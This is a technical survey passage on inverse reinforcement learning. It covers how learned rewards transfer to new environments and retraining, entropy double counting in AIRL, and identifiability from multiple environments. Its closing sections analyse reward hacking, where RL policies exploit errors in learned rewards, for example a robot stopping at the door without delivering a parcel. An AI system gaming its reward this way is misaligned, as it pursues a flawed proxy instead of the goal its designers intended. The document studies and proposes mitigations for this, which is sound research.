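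The theorem combines the two kinds of agent, which severely limits where it applies. A policy that is optimal for SAC gives every action a nonzero probability, proportional to exp(Q/α), while a plain maximiser takes only the best actions. If the Q-functions differ only by a function of the state, one policy can meet both descriptions only when all the actions in each state are equally good and the policy picks evenly among them. The extra term is then −γα times the average logarithm of the number of actions in the next state. This is constant, and so does no harm, unless some states offer more actions than others, as the two halls do.

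A deterministic expert is the most natural example of a plain maximiser. With discrete actions, it takes one action with probability 1, so log π* is 0 and the extra term vanishes. SAC could only approach this policy, and would need ever larger differences in reward to get closer.

With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, π* is a probability density, and its logarithm can be large. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, the logarithm averages 3.19 for each dimension of the action. This average too is a constant if the expert's actions vary by the same amount in every state, and a constant does not change the best policy when episodes have a fixed length. The term can distort the reward only if the expert behaves more randomly in some states than in others.

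The first version of *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that trained SAC agents supplied the demonstrations in all three source environments, so the experts were not plain maximisers. It also reports a standard deviation of 0.01 for the demonstrations. If this refers to noise in the actions, as it probably does, the expert was about equally random everywhere, and the theorem would predict almost no distortion.

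### Counting entropy twice

The soft Bellman equation in the proof uses r′ as SAC's reward, but AIRL gives the learner f − log π, which already contains an entropy bonus with a temperature of 1.

PPO-AIRL therefore has an entropy bonus too. Its total temperature is 1 (if PPO adds no bonus of its own), and SAC-AIRL's is 1 + α. With α = 0.2, both rewards would contain a policy term by the theorem's reasoning, with a coefficient of 1 for PPO and 1.2 for SAC. The paper's contrast between a reward with the term and one without it would then no longer hold.

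Counting entropy twice can still leave a trace, by keeping the learner from matching the expert. We can work out its size at the junction, where the expert takes the bridge on 73% of trips, so the log-odds of bridge to tunnel are 1. Let ℓ be the learner's log-odds and T its total temperature. With an ideal discriminator, f favours the left turn by 1 and the bridge itself by 1 − ℓ, the log-ratio of the state occupancies. The learner settles where

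Tℓ = 1 + (1 − ℓ), so ℓ = 2/(1 + T).

The frozen f then favours the whole bridge trip by 2 − ℓ, or 2T/(1 + T). The correct value is 1.

| Training algorithm and signal | Total temperature | Learner's bridge trips | Advantage of the bridge trip under f | New policy's bridge trips at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with f − log π | 1 | 73% | 1.00 | 73% |
| SAC (α = 0.2) with f − log π | 1.2 | 71% | 1.09 | 75% |
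| SAC (α = 0.2) with f alone | 0.2 | 84% | 0.33 | 58% |

SAC's extra entropy bonus makes the learner slightly too random, so the discriminator slightly exaggerates the expert's preference. Dropping −log π from the reward avoids counting entropy twice, but with a temperature of 0.2 the learner then becomes too consistent, and f captures only a third of the preference. A state-only reward g shows the same differences between bridge and tunnel. To get the right answer from SAC, one could train it on f alone with α set to 1.

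The training algorithm affects the learned reward here, but every version still scores the bridge higher. An error of 0.09 seems too small to explain rewards that fail completely.

### The maze and ant experiments

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests its recommended combination, PPO-AIRL for the reward and SAC for the new policy, on five transfers. Three use mazes, of which one moves the wall to the other side, as Fu and colleagues did, and two add barriers. The other two transfers use the simulated ant, one with two legs disabled and one with legs twice the normal length.

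The paper tests all four combinations of PPO and SAC, with either algorithm used to learn the reward and either used to train the new policy. It also includes OPIRL (another IRL method that reuses old data), a policy copied by behavioural cloning and moved without retraining, a random policy, and SAC trained on the true reward. Each method has five random seeds.

PPO-AIRL followed by SAC performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward in all five transfers. The paper presents learning curves but no table of final scores, so the remaining gap can't be stated exactly. PPO-AIRL followed by PPO did as well only in the maze with the moved wall. Rewards learned with SAC-AIRL led to poor performance whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

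The frozen reward came from PPO-AIRL in both cases, so the difference between PPO and SAC in the new environment shows how much a retraining test depends on the retraining algorithm. Scores on the true reward also differ by algorithm. Fu and colleagues' TRPO policy scored 315.5 on the disabled ant, while *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) reports an average of 1089 for SAC. A low score on a learned reward may therefore be due to a weak optimiser.

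The paper also tested six copies of PPO-AIRL's reward saved during the last million steps of training in the basic maze and in the ant environment. All six transferred well, so the reward's success did not depend on a lucky stopping point. Results were similar with 10,000 and with a million recorded steps of demonstration.

The comparison between the two ways of learning the reward is less well controlled. In the first version of *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, SAC-AIRL trained for 1.5 million steps in the mazes and 3 million on the ant, while PPO-AIRL trained for 5 million and 10 million. The stated aim was to let each imitated policy converge without overfitting. But PPO's discriminator was trained on more than three times as much of the learner's behaviour, and the learner changed more slowly, so the discriminator had more opportunity to learn to recognise poor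 behaviour.

All five transfers change the environment, so they don't test whether the SAC-AIRL reward also fails in the environment where AIRL learned it. If it does, the failure would have little to do with disentangling goals from dynamics. A retraining test in the source environment would settle this.

The paper's pseudocode sets the transferred reward to log D − log(1 − D), the whole training signal, which includes −log π. It does not specify which policy π refers to during retraining. If π is the old learner's policy, the frozen reward contains that policy's action probabilities, which AIRL was designed to remove. If π is the new learner's policy, SAC counts entropy twice in the new environment, so the proposed method has the same flaw that, according to the theorem, causes SAC-AIRL to fail.

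An algorithm that reuses old data without an entropy bonus would help separate the possible causes. The paper reports results for one, TD3, in the basic maze. Its returns varied widely over ten seeds, which the paper attributes to vanishing gradients, so the results don't show whether a reward learned without the bonus would transfer. TD3 is also awkward to combine with AIRL because its policy is deterministic and, as Arnob notes, AIRL's discriminator needs a policy that assigns probabilities to actions.

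### Off-Policy AIRL

Arnob had already combined AIRL with SAC and compared four versions of the learner's reward. Two used the full signal, f − log π, and two used only the reward term, without −log π or the shaping. In each pair, one version's reward term depended on the state alone and the other's on the state and action. On the ant with all four legs working, the state-only reward term by itself gave by far the best imitation. Arnob ran this comparison with only one random seed and did not repeat it in other environments, because the difference was so large.

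Double counting can do more damage than the junction figures suggest if SAC takes large steps. In the earlier state with two actions, f is log 0.8 for A and log 0.2 for B. SAC moves the policy towards exp(Q/α), where Q contains −log π from the previous policy. A learner that plays A 80% of the time has a signal of 0 for both actions. If α were 0.2 and SAC fully optimised the policy at each round, the learner's next policy would play A 50% of the time, the one after that 99.9%, and the one after that almost never. Each round would multiply the difference between the policy's log-odds and their equilibrium value by −1/α, or −5.

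SAC normally takes small steps, which damp these swings, and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports good imitation with the full signal. Still, the calculation may explain why removing −log π helped Arnob so much, even if the reward has no permanent policy term.

Arnob then tested transfer with the state-only term. In the maze with the moved wall, the new policies reached the goal, but their performance varied a lot between runs. Transfer to the disabled ant failed. The maze result counts against the claim that SAC cannot produce a transferable reward. The ant result is harder to interpret because Arnob continued training the imitation policy instead of starting a new one, and a policy that already walks on four legs may explore too little to find a two-legged gait.

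Exploration mattered in the maze, where starting each episode from a random point along a trained agent's path improved the scores and made them vary less, although the learned reward stayed the same. For the ant, Arnob suggests that the leg sizes may have favoured Fu and colleagues' method. But SAC scored 1089 with the same body when it trained on the true reward, so the body did not prevent SAC from learning to walk.

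### A second explanation

Zhang and colleagues present the same five transfers without the entropy theorem, and now blame the variance of SAC's updates. An algorithm that learns from old data may need to weight each action by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where π_b is the policy that collected the data. These weights have mean 1 and variance E[(π/π_b)²] − 1, which is zero only if the two policies agree. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra variance makes training unstable and the learned reward worse.

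This does not describe SAC well. SAC estimates the value of the next state using an action from the current policy, so its standard update has no such weight, as the equations in Arnob show. The variance calculation also treats the weight and the rest of the update as independent, although both depend on the same action. SAC-AIRL's training may well be unstable, but Zhang and colleagues don't measure the variance of its updates, so their experiments cannot confirm this explanation.

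Entropy is unlikely to be the cause. Fu and colleagues' AIRL and Ni and colleagues' f-IRL both used an entropy bonus while learning the reward, and still produced rewards that could train new policies.

The transfer experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that learned rewards depend on the training algorithm, but not that they depend on the policy. The theorem describes a mismatch between the objective that IRL assumes and the expert's actual objective, and it applies to any learner with an entropy bonus, including one that PPO trains on AIRL's signal. To test whether entropy contributes to SAC-AIRL's poor rewards, one could train SAC on f alone, set α to 1 and give it as many training steps as PPO. The two learners would then have the same objective, and any remaining difference between their rewards would have to come from how the algorithms train.

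## Using a frozen reward in a new environment

When a goal includes penalties for actions, the learned reward has to depend on the action as well as the state. Before moving such a reward to a new environment, we need to know which parts of it were determined by the demonstrations and which are artifacts of training.

### What one environment determines

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for tasks of fixed length and an entropy-regularised expert, adding a function to the reward leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged if and only if that function consists of potential shaping plus changes to state-action pairs the expert never reaches. More demonstrations from the same environment cannot resolve either ambiguity.

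An entropy-regularised expert gives every action some probability, so in a finite environment the only state-action pairs it never reaches are those that no policy could reach. Those pairs start to matter if the new environment has a different starting state or allows new transitions between states.

A finite set of demonstrations leaves out far more. Suppose the driver at the junction can also take a ferry with a reward of −8, compared with −1 for the bridge and −2 for the tunnel. The driver takes the ferry about once in 1,500 trips, so there is a 94% chance that 100 recorded trips don't include it. Without a ferry trip in the data, we cannot tell whether the ferry's reward is −8 or −20.

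*Fast Rates* describes both problems with one quantity, the curvature of the fitting loss, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. The curvature is zero for shaping and for unreachable pairs, and small for pairs that the expert rarely visits. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But this error is weighted by the curvature, so the guarantee is weak where the expert seldom goes. At the junction, estimating the difference between bridge and tunnel with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 trips, while the same precision for the ferry takes about 6,000.

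### Adding a second environment

Every reward that explains a policy π_E has the form log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], with V free. If the same expert pursues the same goal in two environments, the reward must have this form in both:

log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γE₂[V₂(s′)].

Here π₁ and π₂ are the expert's policies, and E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in each environment. Each state has two unknowns, V₁ and V₂, and each state-action pair gives one equation. If the environments are identical, the equations only require V₁ and V₂ to be equal, so their shared value can be anything. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine both up to a constant.

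The room with two exits shows how this works. Write L and R for the rewards of the two actions, and G and E for the rewards of the goal room and the empty room. The expert's log-odds of choosing L over R are 1 before the exits swap and −1 afterwards, so

(L + G) − (R + E) = 1

(L + E) − (R + G) = −1.

Adding the equations gives L = R, and subtracting them gives G − E = 1. With only one of the equations, we couldn't distinguish a preference for the action from a preference for the room.

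The method also works with the heavy door, which reduced the reward for L by 1.5 and caused errors in the state-only reward. The log-odds are then −0.5 and −2.5, which correctly give L − R = −1.5 and G − E = 1. The equations still don't determine how much waiting in the starting room would be worth, but adding a third environment in which the agent can wait would.

The argument requires the expert to be the same in both environments, including how randomly it acts. Suppose there is no heavy door, but the expert's temperature is 2 after the swap instead of 1. Its log-odds are then −0.5, and solving the equations gives L − R = 0.25 and G − E = 0.75. The expert has no preference for L over R, so the 0.25 comes entirely from its added randomness.

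Cao and colleagues proved results of this kind, as did Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these works show two sufficiently different environments can be enough if the expert's policy in each is known.

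A deadline can partly substitute for a second environment in identifying the reward. Even if the reward is the same at every step, an expert with a deadline faces a different problem at each step because less time remains. At the last step there is no future to consider, so the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) allows the reward to change over time and looks for the one that changes least often. Its algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period of constant reward as far as the expert's policy allows. The paper also looks for rewards built from as few features as possible. Both approaches choose the simplest reward by some measure, so they recover the true reward only if it is simple by the same measure.

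### How much of a reward carries over

Transfer is a matter of degree, although "sufficiently different" suggests a yes-or-no test. We can treat a reward as a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. The directions in which changing this list would alter the expert's behaviour form the *identifiable subspace* of the environment. In the room example, this subspace contains a single direction, which raises L and G and lowers R and E by the same amount.

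If we fit the reward by gradient steps from zero, it moves only in that direction and ends at 0.25 for L and G and −0.25 for R and E. These values explain the expert's behavior perfectly. We then freeze this reward and change the exits so that L leads to the goal only some of the time and R leads there the rest of the time. The loss in the last column includes the entropy bonus.

| Chance that L leads to the goal | Angle between identifiable directions | New policy picks L, frozen reward | New policy picks L, true reward | Loss |
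|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0° | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| 90% | 6° | 71% | 69% | 0.001 |
| 50% | 45° | 62% | 50% | 0.030 |
| 0% | 90° | 50% | 27% | 0.120 |

The loss grows with the angle between the two directions. After a complete swap, they are at right angles, and the frozen reward gives the new policy no guidance. More generally, a reward learned in one environment transfers to another if their identifiable subspaces overlap enough. Villin and colleagues attribute this general argument to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024).

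The angle also determines how useful an environment is as a second source of demonstrations. An environment in which L leads to the goal 90% of the time adds a new equation, which identifies the reward in principle, but the equation is nearly the same as the original one. The standard error of G − E is about ten times as large as with a complete swap, so the same accuracy takes about a hundred times as many demonstrations. Demonstrations are therefore most useful when they come from environments to which the current reward transfers poorly.

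### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Villin and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. In each round, the learner chooses an environment from a fixed set, and the expert demonstrates there. The method suits a laboratory that can easily change the friction or weight of an object but has to pay a skilled operator for every demonstration.

The algorithm first goes through the environments in turn as a warm-up. It then keeps a running total of the curvature from all the demonstrations so far, which describes how much information it has in each direction. It compares the curvature in each available environment with this total and chooses the environment that would add the most information. After 50 demonstrations in the original rooms, for example, it would choose the swapped ones.

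Villin and colleagues proved that, after the warm-up, the worst loss in any environment on the menu falls in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Errors in the reward shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. In the table above, errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the log-odds produce losses of 0.001, 0.030 and 0.120. The number of environments on the menu affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate.

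The bound has an extra term for an environment that is not on the menu. This term measures how much the new environment depends on directions that no environment on the menu reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert is optimal with a known temperature. A suboptimal expert adds an error proportional to how far it falls short of optimal. The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget in their experiments.

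The experiment tested the algorithm on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, ten of them for learning. After 100 demonstrations, each learned reward was frozen and used to train policies in 1,000 new environments, and the worst loss was recorded. In a "uniform" menu of environments, rewards transfer about equally badly between any two environments. In a "mixed" menu, they transfer much better between some pairs than others.

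| Method | Worst loss × 100, uniform menu | Worst loss × 100, mixed menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement on the uniform menu comes from using several environments, in any order. Choosing among them helps mainly when the menu is mixed.

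The row for behavioural cloning is more surprising because its policy, without retraining, did better in the new environments than policies trained there on a reward from one environment. These figures suggest that a reward does not transfer better than a policy when the reward can depend on actions and the demonstrations come from a single environment. Better transfer is often given as a reason to use IRL.

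In a test with 100 small mazes, choosing mazes actively reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as going through them in turn did after 100. This result came from the version without a warm-up, which the theorem does not cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal, an entropy-regularised expert wanders at random, which shows that all the places it can reach are equally good. A person in such a maze would probably search for a way through or give up, and the algorithm would wrongly infer a preference from either. So the choice of environments can make the method depend more on its model of the expert.

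### Correcting the reward in the target environment

Sometimes nobody can ask for more demonstrations, but there are records of what happens in the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, using expert demonstrations from a source environment and transitions without rewards from a target environment, where the policy will be used.

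The obvious method is to learn the reward in the source environment, freeze it, and then solve the control problem in the target environment. Training in the source environment rarely solves its equations exactly, so the frozen reward contains the remaining error. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. The two methods give the same result with unlimited data and exact solutions.

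A one-equation example shows why the two-stage and joint methods differ in practice. Suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is q = 10, but training stops at q = 9. The right-hand side is then 9.1, so the equation is off by 0.1. Dividing this error by 1 − 0.9 gives 1, the amount missing from q. The two-stage method uses q = 9 in the target without correcting it, while the joint method, near the solution, behaves as if it had added the missing 1 first.

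The correction cannot fix errors in the source data. If the data gave an estimate of 0.88 instead of 0.9, both methods would target about 8.3.

Hao and colleagues assume that the expert is entropy-regularised and that both environments share one reward. The data must also cover the situations that matter in the target environment. Their main analysis treats the expert's policy as known. They remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping with an *anchor*, which fixes the average reward of a chosen policy in every state. In a medical task, for example, the anchor might set the reward for giving no treatment to a known value in each state.

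An anchor makes the reward unique but does not guarantee that it is correct. In the room example, suppose we set R to 0, along with the reward for the only available action in each of the other rooms. The expert's log-odds then force L to be 1. This reward explains the expert perfectly, but after the swap a new policy reaches the goal only 27% of the time. To get the right reward, we would have had to give the goal room a value of 1, which is what we were using IRL to find out. Hao and colleagues state that their work starts after someone has chosen the anchor.

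Both methods were tested in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. The source data contained 2,500 episodes and the target data 25,000. The experiment also included a version called Coupled-Offset, which starts from the two-stage solution and learns a joint correction to it. These are the results for the lowest temperature, 0.05.

| Method | Error in target values | Error in reward | Regret in the target |
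|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 83.38 | 5.63 | 0.171 |
| Joint | 6.74 | 4.76 | 0.168 |
| Coupled-Offset | 6.42 | 18.62 | 0.168 |

The joint method reduced the error in the estimated values by more than 90%, but regret (how far the policy falls short of the best one) fell by less than 2%. A policy depends only on how the values of the actions in a state compare, so an error that raises or lowers them all by the same amount doesn't affect it. The gains at higher temperatures were also small.

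Coupled-Offset had more than three times the two-stage method's reward error, yet its policy did as well as the best. Most of that error came from the no-treatment action, which served as the anchor and so affected every other reward. Low regret in one target environment therefore does not show that the learned reward describes the expert's goal, because the reward may contain errors that would show up only in a different environment.

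### Places the demonstrations missed

Even if the dynamics stay the same, a policy that starts somewhere new has to pass through states that the demonstrations missed. There, most IRL methods can only lower the reward. If the reward is a table fitted by plain gradient steps, its final value in such a state is

starting value − step size × (total of the learner's occupancies over training).

The learned reward for a state off the demonstrated path depends on how often the learner strayed there. A state next to the path that the learner often entered by mistake can end up with a lower reward than a remote state it never tried. The reward would then discourage a new policy that starts in the remote state from approaching the path. A neural network may smooth out such differences, but the objective does not require the reward to increase towards the goal.

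Szot and colleagues tested this directly with a navigation task in which an agent has to reach the centre of a square. They trained new policies on frozen rewards from their own method, BC-IRL, and from four others. Some policies started in the same places as the demonstrations, and others started in places that did not overlap with those. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, averaged over three training runs.

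| Method | Co-trained policy | Retrained, same starts | Retrained, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, exact | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning produced the best policy during training, but its reward was the worst when used afterwards. That reward failed the retraining test even from the original starting points, so changing the starting points cannot explain the failure. AIRL and f-IRL passed that test and got worse only when the starting points changed.

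The exact version of maximum-entropy IRL used no learner to estimate Z and also fell short, so sampling errors cannot be the whole explanation. However, the runs varied so much that the standard error for AIRL with new starts, 0.78, was larger than the average.

AIRL's reward was mostly flat away from the demonstrations rather than misleading. When Szot and colleagues trained a new policy on it for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the policy found the centre and ended at 0.08. The reward was already high at the goal, but a policy had to get there by chance, which could take impractically long in a larger space. Where a network's extrapolation is wrong rather than just flat, longer training can do harm, because a policy may find and exploit the errors.

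### Learning a reward through the policy it produces

BC-IRL (BC stands for behavioural cloning) adjusts the reward so that the learner's next training step brings its policy closer to the expert's. It measures closeness by comparing the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states.

A simplified case shows why this can produce a useful reward in new places. Suppose the agent picks a position x on a line, the reward R depends on that position, and the expert always picks 0. With a step size of α, one training step moves the learner to

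x′ = x + α R′(x),

where R′ is the slope of the reward. BC-IRL tries to make the squared error (x′ − 0)² small. It would be zero if the slope at x were −x/α. If the learner tries many positions during training, the reward that satisfies this at all of them is

R(x) = −x²/(2α),

a bowl turned upside down with its peak at the expert's choice. It points towards the goal from everywhere the learner has been, although the expert only ever demonstrated one position. Szot and colleagues found much the same shape in the navigation task, where BC-IRL's reward resembled a quadratic bowl centred on the goal.

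They also tested the method on a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. The reward was learned from 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube 20 cm wide. They then widened the cube and either trained a new policy on the frozen reward or reused the old policy unchanged.

| What they moved to the new targets | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
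| BC-IRL's reward, with a new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL's reward, with a new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL's policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL's policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL's policy | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning's policy | 86% | 56% | 35% |

At 40 cm, even AIRL's reward was far more useful than any of the old policies. At 55 cm, it was no better than the old policies, and only BC-IRL's reward still helped. The results were similar when Szot and colleagues left out the original cube so that every target was new. In the widest region, BC-IRL then succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 34% for AIRL.

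In another task, three robot fingers each had to reach a point after a single demonstration. The error with BC-IRL's reward was about half the error with AIRL's for all three ranges of new starting positions.

These tasks all involve reaching a point, so they particularly suit a reward that rises towards a target, which BC-IRL's objective tends to produce. The experiments changed the starts and targets but not the dynamics, so they don't show whether BC-IRL's reward would still work after a change like the swapped exits. Because the reward depends only on the state, it would have the same difficulty with action costs as any other state-only reward.

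### Where the learner still enters

Unlike GAIL's log-odds reward, BC-IRL's finished reward has no term for the learner's policy. But the algorithm computes every reward update from the current policy and the states that policy visited, so two learners with different histories would change the same reward differently. In the example on the line, the bowl extends only as far as the learner explored. The reward is less closely tied to the states visited, because the learner's exploration now adds useful information, but it depends on that exploration more than before.

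Szot and colleagues could have reduced this dependence by training a policy from scratch for every candidate reward. The result would then depend on the reward and the training algorithm, not on what the previous learner had done. They judged that this would take too many steps in complex tasks, so each round continues from the previous round's policy. In the simple navigation task, more policy steps per round made little difference.

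The earlier example with one state and two actions shows that this method can also end with the same reward for every action, as GAIL can. The expert plays A 80% of the time, and we use the log-likelihood of its actions in place of the squared error. Let δ be the reward for A minus the reward for B, and let p be the learner's probability of playing A. Without an entropy bonus, one training step changes the learner's log-odds by α p(1 − p)δ. The reward stops changing when the updated learner plays A 80% of the time, but the learner stops changing only when δ is 0. Once both have stopped changing, the two actions therefore have the same reward, and freezing it preserves no information about the expert's preference for A.

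With an entropy bonus of temperature 1, the learner stops changing when its log-odds equal δ. The reward then settles at the correct value, δ = log 4, or 1.39. The problem did not arise in the example on the line because the reward there could keep the slopes it had learned at positions the learner had since left, which is impossible with only two actions.

A harder version of the navigation task gives some evidence that a reward's dependence on the policy it was learned with matters in practice. Szot and colleagues put an obstacle between the agent and the goal, lengthened the episodes from 5 to 50 steps and supplied 100 demonstrations. The policy trained alongside BC-IRL's reward ended at a squared distance of 0.08 from the goal. New policies trained on the frozen reward, from the same starting points, averaged 0.62. New policies trained on f-IRL's frozen reward did about as well, at 0.61,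 although f-IRL's original policy had done much worse than BC-IRL's, at 0.41. There were only three runs and the standard error was 0.60, so one or two failed runs could explain BC-IRL's decline. Still, BC-IRL showed no such decline without the obstacle, and a policy that improves step by step with its reward may get past the obstacle when a new policy trained on the finished reward does not. Policies trained on a simple hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal also did better here than those trained on BC-IRL's reward.

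The learned reward also depends on the training algorithm. The ideal reward is a bowl with steepness 1/α, where α is the step size, so halving the step size makes it twice as steep. The steepness matters only if the new learner has an entropy bonus. BC-IRL also has to differentiate through the policy update, which rules out algorithms such as SAC in their usual form during reward learning. Szot and colleagues used PPO both to learn the navigation reward and to train new policies on it, so their results do not show whether a different algorithm could use the same reward.

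## Reward hacking with frozen and with co-trained rewards

A policy trained on a learned reward may exploit errors in it. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the learned reward while the true objective stalls or falls, so diagnosing it requires measuring both. If a new policy scores high on the learned reward but low on the true one, it has hacked the reward. If it scores low on both, the problem is optimisation, as in Szot and colleagues' navigation task, where AIRL's reward was too flat to guide a policy.

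A frozen reward no longer falls in states that a policy visits too often. A new policy starts out behaving differently from the old one, so it can reach states where the reward was never corrected and exploit any error there for as long as it trains.

The largest error matters more than the average one. Suppose the learned reward is 10 in the states the expert prefers, and a neural network estimates the reward in 200 states that nobody visited. If its estimates are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, each has only a 0.6% chance of exceeding 10. But there is a 71% chance that at least one does, and a policy that maximises return will go to that state if it can.

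*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an early example of an error that was invisible in the training data. The learned reward closely matched the true one on transitions from an expert's policy, but it relied on a coincidence in that environment. In a changed environment, it would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of 0.

### The fragility study

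McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, applied the retraining test to rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations. A labeller compares two short segments of behaviour, σ₁ and σ₂, and the model assumes that the labeller prefers the first with probability

exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)),

where R is the summed reward of a segment. The policy in training supplies the segments, so the data depend on the learner, as they do in adversarial imitation. McKinney and colleagues generated the labels from this formula using the true reward, so misjudgements outside the model cannot explain the failures they found.

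One experiment on HalfCheetah varied the total training of the original policy from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, ten rewards were learned and five new policies were trained on each reward. Training the original policies for longer made them better but made the new policies worse.

Most of the segments showed good running with 8 million steps, while those with 1 million covered the whole range from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward trained mostly on good running gives little guidance to a policy that is just starting to learn. Luo and colleagues' converged discriminators had a similar problem, so it is not limited to adversarial training. However, these results concern the true return, which can be low without any hacking if the reward guides early policies badly.

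A second experiment shows reward hacking more clearly. An agent in a 20-by-20 grid earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policies mostly stayed there, so few comparisons covered the outer room, and the reward network gave some outer-room cells spuriously high values. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

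When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies barely changed, so testing only those would have missed the benefit. In the example with 200 unvisited states, averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation of the guesses from 4 to 1.8, and the chance that any guess exceeds 10 falls from 71% to about two in a million. Real networks trained on similar data share some of their errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

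Longer training did not cause this harm in a simpler 10-by-10 grid. New policies kept performing well even though the learned reward moved further from the true one, as measured by a distance that ignores reward shaping and scale. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment, the original policy either finds the best behaviour in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails.

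### Later retraining tests

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in imitation learning. Rewards from GAIL-like methods consistently failed to train good policies from scratch, even in the original environment. They attribute this to the small policy steps these methods take. Classical maximum-entropy IRL finds the best policy for every candidate reward, which serves as a kind of retraining test in each round, whereas GAIL only needs a reward that improves its current policy. Their remedy combines ensembles of reward models, random policy resets and a more stable loss. The resets probably help by putting the behaviour of untrained policies back into the data.

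Other results are less consistent. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new policies usually did slightly worse than the co-trained ones for a simulated two-legged walker, but sometimes did better for a four-legged one. Rewards that also encoded the environment's dynamics were generally easier to reuse.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a faulty reward and trains new policies on the result. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the repair used, which ties the repaired reward to the training algorithm.

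Longer training gives a policy more chances to find errors in its reward, and a larger policy may also find more of them. McKinney and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which larger policies sometimes scored higher on a flawed hand-written reward but lower on the true one.

Freezing a reward can also work well. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze a reward model after an initial period of training and used it in place of the environment's flawed reward. The resulting policies matched an oracle baseline on the true objective in five of seven tasks, although more runs failed than with the paper's own method, which screens new experience before learning from it. In the continuous control tasks, the reward model was frozen when random exploration ended. Its training data therefore included plenty of poor behaviour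 but none from a policy trained to exploit the flaw, which may explain its success.

### The argument for co-training

A co-trained reward can correct errors as the learner finds them, because it keeps falling in states the learner visits too often. *DrS* argues that rewards learned only from a fixed dataset are easy to exploit, because an agent can enter a state outside the dataset and receive a wrong signal.

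Co-training prevents hacking only if the hack differs from the expert's behaviour and the discriminator detects the difference in time to redirect the learner, and either condition can fail.

### Hacks that resemble the expert

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel but can't move its arm as quickly as the expert. It can deliver the parcel slowly, or it can drive to the door exactly as the expert does, which is most of the trip, and stop there without delivering it. Here are the returns under two rewards that both fit the demonstrations.

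| Behaviour | Parcel delivered? | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's delivery | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Slow delivery | Yes | 6 | 8 |
| Stopping at the door | No | 9 | 2 |

The expert ranks first under both rewards, but a robot trained on reward 1 stops at the door. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) calls a reward *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. Only reward 2 meets this condition. More demonstrations of perfect deliveries would not necessarily reveal the problem, because the two rewards differ only in how they rank imperfect behaviour.

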